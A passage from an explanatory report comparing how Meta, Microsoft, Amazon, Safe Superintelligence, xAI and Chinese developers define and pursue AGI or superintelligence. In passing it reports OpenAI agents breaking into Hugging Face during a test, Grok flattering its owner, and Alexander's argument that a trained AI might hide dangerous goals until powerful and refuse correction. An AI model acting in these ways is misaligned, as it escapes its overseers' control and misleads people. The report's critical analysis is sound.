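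Zuckerberg's remedy is for Meta and other companies to build enough computing power to use some for self-improvement and still devote the "significant majority" to people's own goals. But his own figure of a 100-fold gain makes this difficult. If Meta had 100 machines and gave 10 to a self-improving system and 90 to its users, the system would have the equivalent of 1,000 machines and the users 90. The users would keep their advantage over the system only if Meta passed each improvement on to their agents almost at once. Zuckerberg writes that rivals copy innovations within months, but also that a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable".

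Zuckerberg also defines alignment unusually, as making an agent share its user's goals instead of its maker's, within legal and safety limits. He argues that people will not adopt agents they cannot trust, so if billions of people use Meta's agents, Meta must have solved alignment to individuals' interests. Meta's history is a reason to doubt this, because billions of people use its apps while the apps' effects on them are in serious dispute. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health.

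### What Meta releases and what it keeps

In January 2024 Zuckerberg promised to make Meta's general intelligence open source "so everyone can benefit". For AI models this usually means publishing the weights, the numbers a model has learned in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) took this as a sign that Meta might retreat from open release. Meta did stop releasing open source models for about a year. Zuckerberg confirmed the pause in August 2026, when he wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon".

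Since then Meta has published weights for some models and withheld them for its best:

| Date in 2026 | Model | How people can get it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, Meta's most capable models | Through Meta's own services, with Full only for subscribers to its coding product |
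| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Weights under Meta's own licence, with "limited commercial terms" |

Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026) reported that Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a home computer with one consumer graphics card. Zuckerberg had both philosophical and competitive reasons for releasing it. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that he called on the US to lower the barriers for US open-source models so they could compete better with Chinese ones.

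Muse Spark Open is a much larger concession. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) calls open-weight releases part of how the company brings "the benefits of personal superintelligence to everyone". The model runs on two top-end Apple desktop computers, which a small business could afford, though not everyone could. Meta gave the model extra safety training, a sensible precaution because a company cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. It also tested the model against its own Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which sets safety thresholds for release.

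In *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta described its model of that name as "a major leap toward personal superintelligence", but it announced no release of the model's weights. People can use the model through Meta's services, though Meta sets the price and the rules and can withdraw access. Zuckerberg warned in August that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Meta avoids that by selling access, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do the same. Meta's promise of openness now applies to its less capable models.

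### Is superintelligence Meta's mission?

The 2024 video was an executive's statement, although it came with a reorganisation. The 2025 letter was closer to an official statement of purpose, because Meta published it on its own website and Zuckerberg wrote of "Meta's vision" rather than his own. He repeated the goal to investors on an October 2025 earnings call, saying he was "very focused" on making Meta the leading frontier laboratory and building personal superintelligence for everyone (Meta, 2025). A year later, he reported "major milestones" toward the same goal in the company's results announcement, including Muse Wonder, which he called "our first frontier model".

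Even so, Meta has not replaced its corporate mission, which its annual report for 2024 described as building the future of human connection and the technology that makes it possible. In August 2026 Zuckerberg connected his own vision to that mission by writing that Meta's mission had been about "putting power in people's hands" since its founding, a phrase broad enough to cover both a photo-sharing app and a superintelligent agent. The gap between his vision and the corporate mission matters less than it would at most companies because he controls a majority of Meta's votes, so nobody at the company can overrule him on it.

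Under a new arrangement, Zuckerberg has offered to share one power with Meta's independent directors, who will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This is a check on him if the directors use it, but it covers release and not training. A self-improving system could do damage before anyone proposed to release it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. Zuckerberg's votes also decide who sits on the board. The arrangement gives nobody a legal right to insist that Meta build superintelligence or give it to everyone.

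Meta's research does follow the goal. When Meta introduced Muse Wonder, it compared scores on tasks it had targeted in the last stage of training with scores on tasks it had not, running the models at several levels of reasoning effort. Given its score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the others than an earlier model's results would have predicted. Meta attributed this to the larger underlying model. Meta chose both sets of tasks itself, but it was at least measuring generality. It said generality also matters commercially because nobody can anticipate everything people will ask of a personal agent.

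PPC Land reports that Meta made $31.08 billion in capital expenditures in the second quarter of 2026, up from $17.01 billion a year earlier, and expected to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion for the full year. Its free cash flow, the money left over after such investment, was only $784 million for the quarter. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint that at the end of 2025 Meta had been about to commit $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone had seen the new models, and that he asked Wang whether he was sure it would work.

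That was a serious risk to take with shareholders' money. But Meta's advertising tools also run on AI, and by mid-2026 one set of them was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $75 billion a year. When the interviewer asked about Muse, Zuckerberg said that superintelligence would let Meta "run the company better". It is hard to tell how much Meta would have spent without the goal of superintelligence. As for the promise of superintelligence for everyone, by October more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts, equal to less than 0.3% of the 3.64 billion people who use a Meta app every day.

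### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's three founders, now runs Microsoft AI. On 6 November 2025 he announced the MAI Superintelligence Team. Shortly before, a new agreement with OpenAI had ended what Fortune (2025) described as a ban on Microsoft's own AGI research and a cap on the size of its models. Karén Simonyan, the group's chief scientist, and other senior researchers turned their attention to the new work, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025).

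Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, starts from the usual definitions of AGI and superintelligence but says he wants to build "humanist superintelligence" instead, meaning "incredibly advanced AI capabilities" that always serve people. These systems would "tend towards the domain specific" and have limits on their autonomy. He rejects "narratives about a race to AGI". Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) nevertheless described the team's targets as "even more ambitious" than AGI. That is true of superintelligence as usually defined, but doubtful for Suleyman's version, which gives up breadth.

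Superintelligence, as usually defined, must be broad, so a system that beats every doctor at diagnosis but can do nothing else doesn't qualify, just as AlphaGo didn't. Suleyman gives up that breadth for safety. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could contain, "in perpetuity", a system designed to keep getting smarter than them. He argues that a series of specialised systems would pose less severe problems.

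His main example is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that correctly diagnosed 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors got about 20% right at most and ordered many more expensive tests. The comparison favors the system because the doctors had to work without colleagues or textbooks, but the gap is still large.

MAI-DxO, however, is a poor example of safety through specialisation, because it relied on a general-purpose language model. The software made the model act as a panel of doctors, and it worked best with one of OpenAI's models. If Microsoft builds its medical and energy systems on ever more capable general models, it will still have to contain those models. Suleyman also wants an AI companion for everyone that helps with learning, work and daily life, which would be a general product much like Meta's personal agent.

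Part of his definition assumes success. He defines humanist superintelligence as "always" working for people, so a system that turned against them would not qualify. This gives engineers a goal but no method for reaching it. He acknowledges that less safe systems might develop faster, and that companies and governments would have to coordinate to prevent this.

Microsoft's corporate mission is still to empower every person and organisation. On the Microsoft AI website, Suleyman gives that group its own mission, to build "the safest, most capable systems that keep humans in control". *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), for which Suleyman was interviewed, reports that Microsoft would put human control first "at the expense of maximum capability". The two statements are hard to reconcile, because a team can't always build both the safest system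 and the most capable one. Accepting a weaker system would be a real sacrifice, but Microsoft has not yet named a model that it held back or weakened for this reason.

### Amazon's AGI organisation

Amazon first used the term AGI for a department. In 2023 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, chose Rohit Prasad, formerly head scientist for the voice assistant Alexa, to lead a central team that would build the company's most ambitious models. AGI became part of Prasad's job title. The organisation makes the Nova family of models, which Amazon uses in its own products and sells to cloud customers. In December 2024 Amazon added an AGI laboratory in San Francisco under David Luan, a co-founder of the start-up Adept, to work on agents that can operate software and, eventually, machines.

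Luan defined AGI in 2025 as a model that could help a person do anything they want to do on a computer, which would be an excellent product for a company that sells software services to businesses. This definition sets a much lower bar than OpenAI's, because a system that helps a person need not be autonomous or better than that person, and it doesn't have to do anything that happens away from a computer.

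In December 2025 Jassy combined the AGI organisation with the teams that design Amazon's chips and work on quantum computing. He put Peter DeSantis, who had made his career in cloud infrastructure, in charge, and Prasad left. The AGI organisation kept its name, but Amazon's stated mission is still to be "Earth's most customer-centric company". Amazon has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it stands to gain from advanced AI whether or not its own researchers build it. Although it has an organisation named after AGI, Amazon probably has the weakest claim of the four companies to have AGI as its mission.

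### Safe Superintelligence and its one product

Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, left the company in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the following month with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They announced that the company would have "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They planned to increase the system's capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and they said having no product cycles would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. OpenAI had also said in 2019 that it did not want to change its focus by building a product, but it launched ChatGPT three years later.

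Investors put $1 billion into Safe Superintelligence in September 2024 and another $2 billion the next spring, at a valuation of $32 billion, when it had a few dozen staff and nothing to sell. In 2025 Meta tried to buy the company, but Sutskever refused and kept it independent. Meta hired Gross instead, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. Hassabis had also turned Facebook down in 2014, but he then sold his company to Google.

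In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever criticised the usual idea of AGI as a system that starts out able to do every job. Humans would not meet that standard, he argued, because they begin knowing rather little and learn each job as they go. He compared the superintelligence he had in mind to a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. It would be better than people at learning and would acquire its knowledge on the job.

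This changes what a finished product would be, because a system that learns by working has to be deployed before it can become fully superintelligent. A company that released nothing until then would never get there. Sutskever told Patel that he was reconsidering the plan to go straight to superintelligence, partly because it might take a long time and partly because he now saw value in letting people experience powerful AI gradually. He still thought that insulation from the market had advantages. If Safe Superintelligence starts releasing products, it will face the commercial pressure it was set up to avoid.

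### Four companies, four questions

| | Does an official text name the goal? | Does the law bind the company to it? | Does research follow it? | What has it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes, as a "vision", beside an older corporate mission | No | Yes, since 2024 and more clearly since 2025 | Most of its free cash flow in one quarter of 2026, for machines that also serve advertising |
| Microsoft | Only for its AI group | No | Yes, in one team | A promise to accept less capability, so far without a public example |
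| Amazon | Only in the name of an organisation | No | Partly, alongside models for cloud customers | Little that it would not have spent on AI products anyway |
| Safe Superintelligence | Yes, as its whole purpose | No charity or public agreement enforces it, as at OpenAI | Yes, entirely | Early revenue and a sale to Meta |

The directors of any of the four companies could legally drop superintelligence as a goal at any time, and nobody could sue to restore it. In practice, dropping it would be hardest for Safe Superintelligence, which would also need a new name, new investors and probably new staff.

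Only some of the companies that replaced AGI with superintelligence adopted a more ambitious goal. In the strict sense, superintelligence is a level of capability beyond AGI, so a system would have to pass AGI to reach it. Sutskever is aiming at something like this. Microsoft's specialised systems would be superhuman but not general, which makes them a different product. Meta's personal agent is largely its old product under a new name, although the self-improving systems Zuckerberg expects would be superintelligent by any definition.

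Superintelligence is also an easier target for a company to keep than AGI. The rough threshold for AGI is human ability, and by 2026 prominent people were saying that AI had passed it. No one has settled how far beyond people a system must go to be superintelligent, so Meta can report milestones toward it every quarter. But the lack of an upper limit is a problem for safety. People can check much of the work of a machine about as capable as they are, but they may be unable to judge the work of a far more capable one. OpenAI's leaders responded to this danger in November 2026 by proposing limits on how far AI should surpass people. Suleyman wants to limit the fields a superintelligence works in and its autonomy, while Zuckerberg would rather make sure that everybody has one.

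## Understanding the universe: xAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and had earlier invested in DeepMind and Vicarious, wants to make superintelligence safe by giving it the right motive. When he started xAI in 2023, he made that motive, understanding the universe, the company's mission. He argued that an AI that wanted this above all would keep people around because they are interesting. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and now includes understanding the universe in its own mission.

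### The goal and its relation to AGI

In April 2023, Musk described a forerunner of xAI, called TruthGPT, on Fox News. It would seek "maximum truth" and "the nature of the universe", and he presented this as the safest approach, according to The Decoder (2023). He announced xAI on 12 July. Its single-page website gave the company's goal as "to understand the true nature of the universe", as reported in Digital Trends' *Elon Musk’s new AI company aims to ‘understand the universe’* (2023). Musk wrote in his announcement that he had formed the company "to understand reality". Neither statement mentions AI, except in the company's name.

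Musk brought up AGI two days later, in a public discussion on Twitter. According to a transcript on Readwise, he said the overarching goal was "to build a good AGI" with the purpose of "just trying to understand the universe". *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023) reported that he also said xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI.

On this account, AGI is a means to understanding the universe, much as DeepMind planned to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else. If xAI treated AGI that way, most of its work would remain after it built AGI. It would also choose a narrower system whenever that promised more discoveries, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold. Tony Wu, one of xAI's founding researchers, seemed to have a scientific programme in mind when he wrote "Solve math and understand the universe" in a launch-day post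 reproduced by Search Engine Journal.

Most of what xAI has built since then is general-purpose AI and products based on it. Its main models, called Grok, run a chatbot, and the company also has an image and video generator. xAI and Tesla are developing Macrohard, a platform meant to create a software company run entirely by AI. SpaceX cites a score on GPQA Diamond as evidence of Grok's scientific ability in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering. Experts wrote and checked the test's questions, so a model can get full marks without discovering anything. As a research goal, understanding the universe has so far been hard to tell apart from building AGI.

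Musk has predicted when AGI will arrive. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive in 2025, or within two years. No such AI arrived in 2025. GPT-5, one of that year's strongest models, fell well short of a well-educated adult on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. In September 2025 Musk wrote that xAI had a chance of reaching AGI with Grok 5, its next major model. SpaceX was still training Grok 5 in June 2026.

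### The argument from curiosity

Musk did not claim to have a proof. He said that he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, that a pause did not seem realistic, and that curiosity was "the best thing I can come up with from an AI safety standpoint". The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, quotes these remarks at length before criticising the idea. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

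1. A company can build a superintelligence whose strongest desire is to find out what is true about the universe.
2. This AI will value things according to how interesting they are.
3. A universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them.
4. The AI will preserve what it finds interesting.
5. It will therefore preserve humanity.

Musk supported the third step by comparing humanity with the rest of the solar system. He said that all the planets, moons and asteroids combined were probably "not as interesting as humanity" (Fortune, 2023).

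Musk had two reasons for preferring curiosity to moral rules. Someone would have to decide whose morality to program, and he did not trust OpenAI to do it. He was also worried about the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous opposite of Luigi in Nintendo's games. The theory is that an AI trained to be good also learns what being bad involves, so a small disturbance could make it bad.

The first reason is a good one, and Alexander shares it, but he thinks the second is weak. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against praising Hitler, and in his experience it always refused and never switched to praising him. If the effect were real, it would also apply to curiosity, and could produce an AI that preferred boring moon dust to interesting cities.

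### Curiosity without care

Alexander points out that plenty of scientists take an interest in fruit flies, and that it "rarely ends well" for the flies. The fourth step is true only in the sense that researchers keep a supply of whatever they are studying. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might keep people in tanks, or dissect a few thousand and simulate the rest. Compassion, law and ethics committees stop most human researchers from treating people this way, but Musk's argument leaves all of these out. He wants an AI that is "pro-humanity", which requires much more than preserving some humans.

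The third step is wrong to compare humanity only with bare rock, because a superintelligence could use the same matter and energy to make something else. Alexander's examples are intelligent lizard-people and a particle accelerator built from the Earth's atoms. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a supplement to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that happy, healthy, free people use a lot of resources for the number of truths they produce, so an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal.

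An AI's interest in humanity can also run out. Suppose, for illustration, that studying humanity gives an AI 100 units of new knowledge in the first year and that this amount halves every ten years, while the giant accelerator would give a steady 10 units a year. After about 33 years, the accelerator would yield more each year. A defender of Musk could reply that people keep producing new art, science and politics, so the amount might not fall so fast, and that the AI would lose little by sparing the Earth, which receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's light. This would probably persuade an AI that was fairly curious and also had some affection for people. But Musk proposed a "maximally curious" AI, which by definition has no reason to give up even a little knowledge for someone else's sake.

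*Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a post on an online forum, distinguishes wanting the truth because it helps with some other goal from wanting it for its own sake, like a child who loves dinosaurs. The argument requires the second, less common kind of curiosity. An AI with the first kind would study people for as long as that served its other goal, so its treatment of them would depend on what the goal was. The post rejects maximal curiosity as an aim for alignment and calls the suggestion actively harmful.

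Musk also conflates curiosity with truthfulness. In the 2023 discussion he described truth-seeking as trying to minimise the error between what one believes and what is true. A reference librarian can have very few false beliefs without ever going beyond the question asked, and an intensely curious spy can lie routinely. An honest chatbot would be useful, but its honesty would not show that it wanted to discover anything or to keep anyone alive.

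### Whether training can produce the trait

The first step is the one on which everything else depends. Developers do not write a goal into a modern AI model. They reward some behaviour and discourage other behaviour, and the model ends up with some tendency that fits the rewards. Alexander imagines an AI that earns rewards whenever it acts curious. It uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to Neptune's moons and passes every test of curiosity. Several different goals would explain this record:

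- It wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it might empty the solar system, because there is nothing left to be wrong about in an empty one. This would also satisfy Musk's wish to minimise error.
- It is curious about things that exist and indifferent to things that do not. It might stop people from having children, who would only complicate matters.
- It is drawn to complexity in the mathematical sense. By Kolmogorov complexity, the measure in Legg and Hutter's formula, random noise is more complex than anything orderly, so it might replace people with noise.

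Alexander admits that the last case is exaggerated, and nobody has seen a model do any of these things. He argues that an AI with any of these goals would behave well until it had the power to do otherwise. Every AI company has this problem, but he thinks xAI's plan makes it worse in one respect. If Musk built an AI that followed orders, he could order it to be curious and then tell it to stop when it began cutting people open. A maximally curious AI would have no reason to obey him. Musk would therefore only partly avoid dictating values, since he would still choose the AI's goal but could not take it back.

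Grok's behavior is some evidence of how well xAI can control a model's character. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) lists times when Grok called itself an incarnation of Hitler, repeated white supremacist conspiracy theories and praised Musk to a suspicious degree. The article is openly hostile to Musk, and a chatbot's outputs do not show what goals a superintelligence would have. Still, xAI did not manage to prevent Grok from flattering its owner, which is close to the opposite of seeking the truth. SpaceX itself warns investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry a heightened risk of misinformation and deceptive outputs.

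### What Musk has said since

Musk's later remarks do more to weaken the conclusion than to defend the argument. In July 2025 he said that he would want to be there to see advanced AI even if it turned out to be bad for humanity (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). After Musk discussed xAI with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk seemed not very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs that follow them are conscious and intelligent.

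That is Mowshowitz's reading, not a quotation, but it fits what Musk had said before. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that expanding "the scope and scale of consciousness" makes it easier to understand the universe. In 2022 he had suggested having more children and "probably" digital consciousness too. If the total amount of consciousness is what matters, and machines can have it, humanity is valuable but replaceable. Alexander raised the same difficulty with his lizard-people, but Musk seems willing to accept the replacement.

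Mowshowitz also reports that xAI's former safety team had left. Musk responded that safety teams have no power and exist to reassure outsiders, and that safety is everyone's job at xAI. Although some companies may well have safety teams for show, someone has to check whether training has produced real curiosity or one of its dangerous imitations, because Musk's plan depends on the answer.

### The mission inside SpaceX

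xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025. SpaceX's purchase of xAI took effect on 2 February 2026, and SpaceX planned to absorb the company fully, according to TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions*. SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June and raised $75 billion. Four days later a shareholder group complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the prospectus did not mention the exodus of xAI's co-founders after the merger, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

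The June prospectus makes xAI's original goal the middle part of SpaceX's longer mission, which is to spread life to other planets, understand what the universe is really like, and carry "the light of consciousness" to the stars. Elsewhere, the company describes its mission as advancing "humanity's understanding of the universe" through truth-seeking AI. This is a safer goal than the one Musk proposed in 2023, because an AI could understand the universe after everyone had died, but to advance humanity's understanding it would have to keep people alive and explain things to them.

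None of these statements mentions AGI. The prospectus's glossary defines "booster catch" and "Kardashev Type II" (a civilisation that uses all the energy of its star), but not AGI. SpaceX comes closest to describing it in the entry for Macrohard, because an AI that could run a whole software company would be highly autonomous and do a lot of valuable work. But it would not have to be better than people at most jobs, which OpenAI's Charter requires of AGI.

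SpaceX is spending as though AI were central. With xAI's results included for all of 2025, AI accounted for $12.7 billion of the group's $20.7 billion in capital expenditure, and the AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion. The company told investors that its total potential market was worth $28.5 trillion, with $22.7 trillion coming from AI applications for businesses and no separate figure for understanding the universe.

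The law does little to hold SpaceX to the goal. Investors can sue over false statements of fact in a prospectus, but a broad aspiration is very hard to prove false, and SpaceX's bylaws require arbitration for certain shareholder claims. Musk has enough votes to elect a majority of the board, so his remarks about AGI are better evidence of what the company will do than most chief executives' remarks are. He can also change his mind without anyone's approval.

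In August 2026 SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, and Musk addressed the new staff. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) cites a report in The Information, based on five anonymous insiders, that he told the staff xAI had "fallen behind". He also said that AI would inevitably become impossible for people to control, so SpaceX had to build it first. Landymore finds this senseless, because it should not matter who builds a machine that nobody can control. The argument from curiosity would give a reason to build it first. If control is impossible, only the machine's original character matters, and the first company to succeed chooses it. But that reason depends on xAI's ability to train the character it wants, and neither Pearl nor Landymore reports that Musk mentioned curiosity at the meeting.

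SpaceX has committed only part of its computing power to being first. In May it had agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips to Anthropic, the rival that Pearl thinks Musk most wants to catch. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month once the full capacity was available, or $15 billion a year, nearly five times what SpaceX's AI business earned in 2025. After the first three months, either company can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice.

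## Chinese developers that name AGI as their goal

Six leading Chinese developers name AGI, or something very like it, as an aim, though the documents in which they do so vary widely in authority. One of the six is DeepSeek, which became famous in January 2025 when its cheap R1 model set off a worldwide fall in technology shares. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, gives his own and his researchers' curiosity as the reason for building AGI.

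| Developer | Stated aim | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | To "explore the essence of AGI" | Statement by the hedge fund that set it up, April 2023 |
| Zhipu | To enable machines to think like humans, on a "journey towards AGI" | Results for 2025, which date the aim to 2019 |
| MiniMax | AI that performs "the full range of human intellectual tasks" | Draft prospectus, December 2025 |
| Moonshot | AGI | Interviews with its founder, from 2024 |
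| Alibaba | AGI, then superintelligence | Call with analysts, February 2025; speech, September 2025 |
| ByteDance's Seed group | New approaches to general intelligence | The group's website |

### The Chinese term for AGI

The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能, in which 通用 means "general" or "all-purpose" and 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence". A translator can write "artificial general intelligence", which suggests a machine as capable as a person, or "general-purpose AI", which may mean only a model with many uses. "General AI" could mean either. *Announcing Google DeepMind* (Hassabis, 2023), written in English to his staff, uses "general AI" and "AGI" for the same thing.

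Descriptions of Zhipu's Hong Kong listing on 8 January 2026 show how much the choice of wording matters. TechNode's *Zhipu AI becomes the world's first public company* (2026) describes Zhipu as the first listed company with "AGI foundation models" as its core business. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) wrote "general artificial intelligence (AGI) foundation models", and the Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) uses "general-purpose artificial intelligence foundation models". TechNode's readers might think that Zhipu sells AGI. The city government's version describes a product that many companies sell, and is closer to the facts. The broker uSMART treated the two terms as equivalent, writing that Zhipu develops "general-purpose large models (AGI)".

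A Chinese text is easier to interpret when it describes what the machine should be able to do or uses the Latin letters "AGI". DeepSeek used the letters in its job advertisements of February 2025, including one for a 深度学习-AGI实习生 ("deep learning–AGI intern") listed in Huanqiu's *实习生月薪过万!DeepSeek梁文锋谈招聘标准*.

### DeepSeek

Liang made his money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that trades with machine learning. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would create an independent research group to pursue AGI. *Chinese Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Won't Use AGI to Trade Stocks* (Xu, 2023) dates the announcement to 14 April and reports that the fund's managing director then had to deny that AGI would be used for trading. He wrote that AGI was "much more useful and valuable" than that.

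The new group became DeepSeek in May. "We're going to do AGI," Liang told Yu (2023) in *The Madness of High-Flyer*. He wanted to test a conjecture that human thinking is essentially a language process, which would mean that language models might lead to human-like AGI. He doubted he could find a commercial reason for the research, "because it's not profitable".

In a second interview with Yu, from July 2024, Liang used the goal to explain an engineering decision. Most Chinese companies were copying the design of Meta's Llama models, which he thought reasonable for anyone who only wanted to build applications. "But our destination is AGI," he said, as translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, and that meant finding new designs that got more out of limited computing power. One of these, multi-head latent attention, cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of what the standard design needed. DeepSeek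 would have wanted lower costs anyway, but the goal seems to have shaped its research, since the company was then the only one of China's seven main model start-ups without a consumer application.

In its Hugging Face profile, DeepSeek calls itself "dedicated to making AGI a reality" and invites readers to "unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity". The profile does not mention safety or the benefit of humanity. High-Flyer did promise AI that "benefits all of humanity" in its 2023 statement, according to Reuters reporter Baptista.

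Liang told Yu that venture capitalists wanted products and an early exit, which made it hard to raise money for research, so High-Flyer funded DeepSeek instead. DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan (more than $7 billion). Liang put in 40% of that himself, according to Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. He has not confirmed the transcript, which comes from a leaked recording. But ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that he was so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round, which suggests that the record is broadly genuine.

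Liang set out a route to AGI at the meeting. DeepSeek would first build models that were useful to DeepSeek itself, so that each one helped to develop the next. He said the main problem was continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training. Once AI had that, he expected general intelligence to follow easily and robots to come later. He admitted that nobody had yet found a working method of continual learning, so the ease he predicted is a guess. He also said that AGI would arrive gradually, with "no critical point", which would mean that DeepSeek never has to announce that it has reached AGI or failed to.

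Liang's attitude to money had changed since 2024, when Yu praised DeepSeek as the only one of the seven start-ups to have stopped "want[ing] it all", meaning both research and commercial success. Asked in 2026 how he would balance AGI against the capital markets, Liang answered, "we want it all". He also said he would not maximise profit, which The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* emphasises. *The DeepSeek Thesis* compares him with Hassabis, who sold DeepMind to Google and, it reports, resigned in August 2026. Liang had his own hedge fund and did not need to sell. The same article notes that nobody raised the dangers of AGI in four hours.

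In a June 2026 recruitment notice, DeepSeek declared, "Humanity is on the eve of AGI" (Liu, 2026, *China’s DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI*). The company planned to at least double every department. Many of the jobs it has advertised this year are more practical than the notice suggests. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) reports 17 openings in March, several of them for specialists in agents. In September, DeepSeek sought 150 engineers for back-end and agent systems (Liu, *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers*). It is hard to tell whether these hires are for products or research, because Liang considers coding agents the most important product at this stage and also wants AI to speed up DeepSeek's own work.

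### What Zhipu and MiniMax tell investors

MiniMax listed in Hong Kong the day after Zhipu, so both companies have had to explain themselves to shareholders. One might expect them to talk about AGI in interviews and about sales in their filings, but Zhipu does both at once. In Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, which uses Zhipu's official English name, the company calls itself a laboratory "driven by the faith in AGI" and offers a formula:

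AGI Commercial Value = Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and customers pay for them by the million. Suppose Zhipu's best model has an intelligence of 50, in invented units, and customers use 100 tokens. The formula gives a value of 5,000. If customers use 200 tokens instead, the value doubles, although the model is no closer to AGI. The formula has no threshold at which a model becomes AGI, and it would work just as well for any other AI product. It is a sales argument that companies can charge more for cleverer models and that customers use more when computing is cheaper.

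Zhipu spent 3.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, more than four times its revenue of 724 million yuan, and made a net loss of 4.7 billion yuan. On the day of the listing, its chief scientist, Tang Jie, announced X-Lab, a unit to work on new model designs and "new cognitive paradigms" as part of the company's long-term plan for AGI. But 74% of Zhipu's revenue came from installing models on customers' own computers or private clouds, which is much like the business of a "traditional software company", a description Zhipu rejects.

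MiniMax, founded in 2022, is more restrained with investors. The company profile reproduced by Caproasia calls it "a leading global Artificial General Intelligence technology company". In the overview of its draft prospectus, MiniMax leaves out the term and commits itself to AI that can perform "the full range of human intellectual tasks", including planning and generalising knowledge from one field to another. This is AGI by the ordinary definition, and it states the goal more clearly than the profile does because it could not be mistranslated as a description of an all-purpose chatbot.

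MiniMax names AGI as its goal, but most of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from two other kinds of product. Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, where people talk to virtual characters, brought in 35%, and Hailuo AI, a video generator, brought in another 33%. The company lost $512 million in that period on revenue of $53 million.

Both companies planned to spend about 70% of the money from their listings on AI research. Zhipu allotted HK$2.9 billion of its net proceeds to research on "general-purpose large AI models", according to the copy of its final prospectus posted by saranormous. MiniMax allotted HK$2.7 billion over five years to research on foundation models, also according to saranormous. These plans are firmer than a stated belief in AGI, because a listed company has to account for how it uses such money. But either company could spend all of it on excellent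 language and video models and never attempt AGI. By June 2026 both were also preparing to list on the Chinese mainland, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).

### Alibaba, Moonshot and ByteDance

Alibaba already had a huge online shopping business when its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts on a call in February 2025 that "our first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI", as Fortune (2025) reported. He promised that the company would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten.

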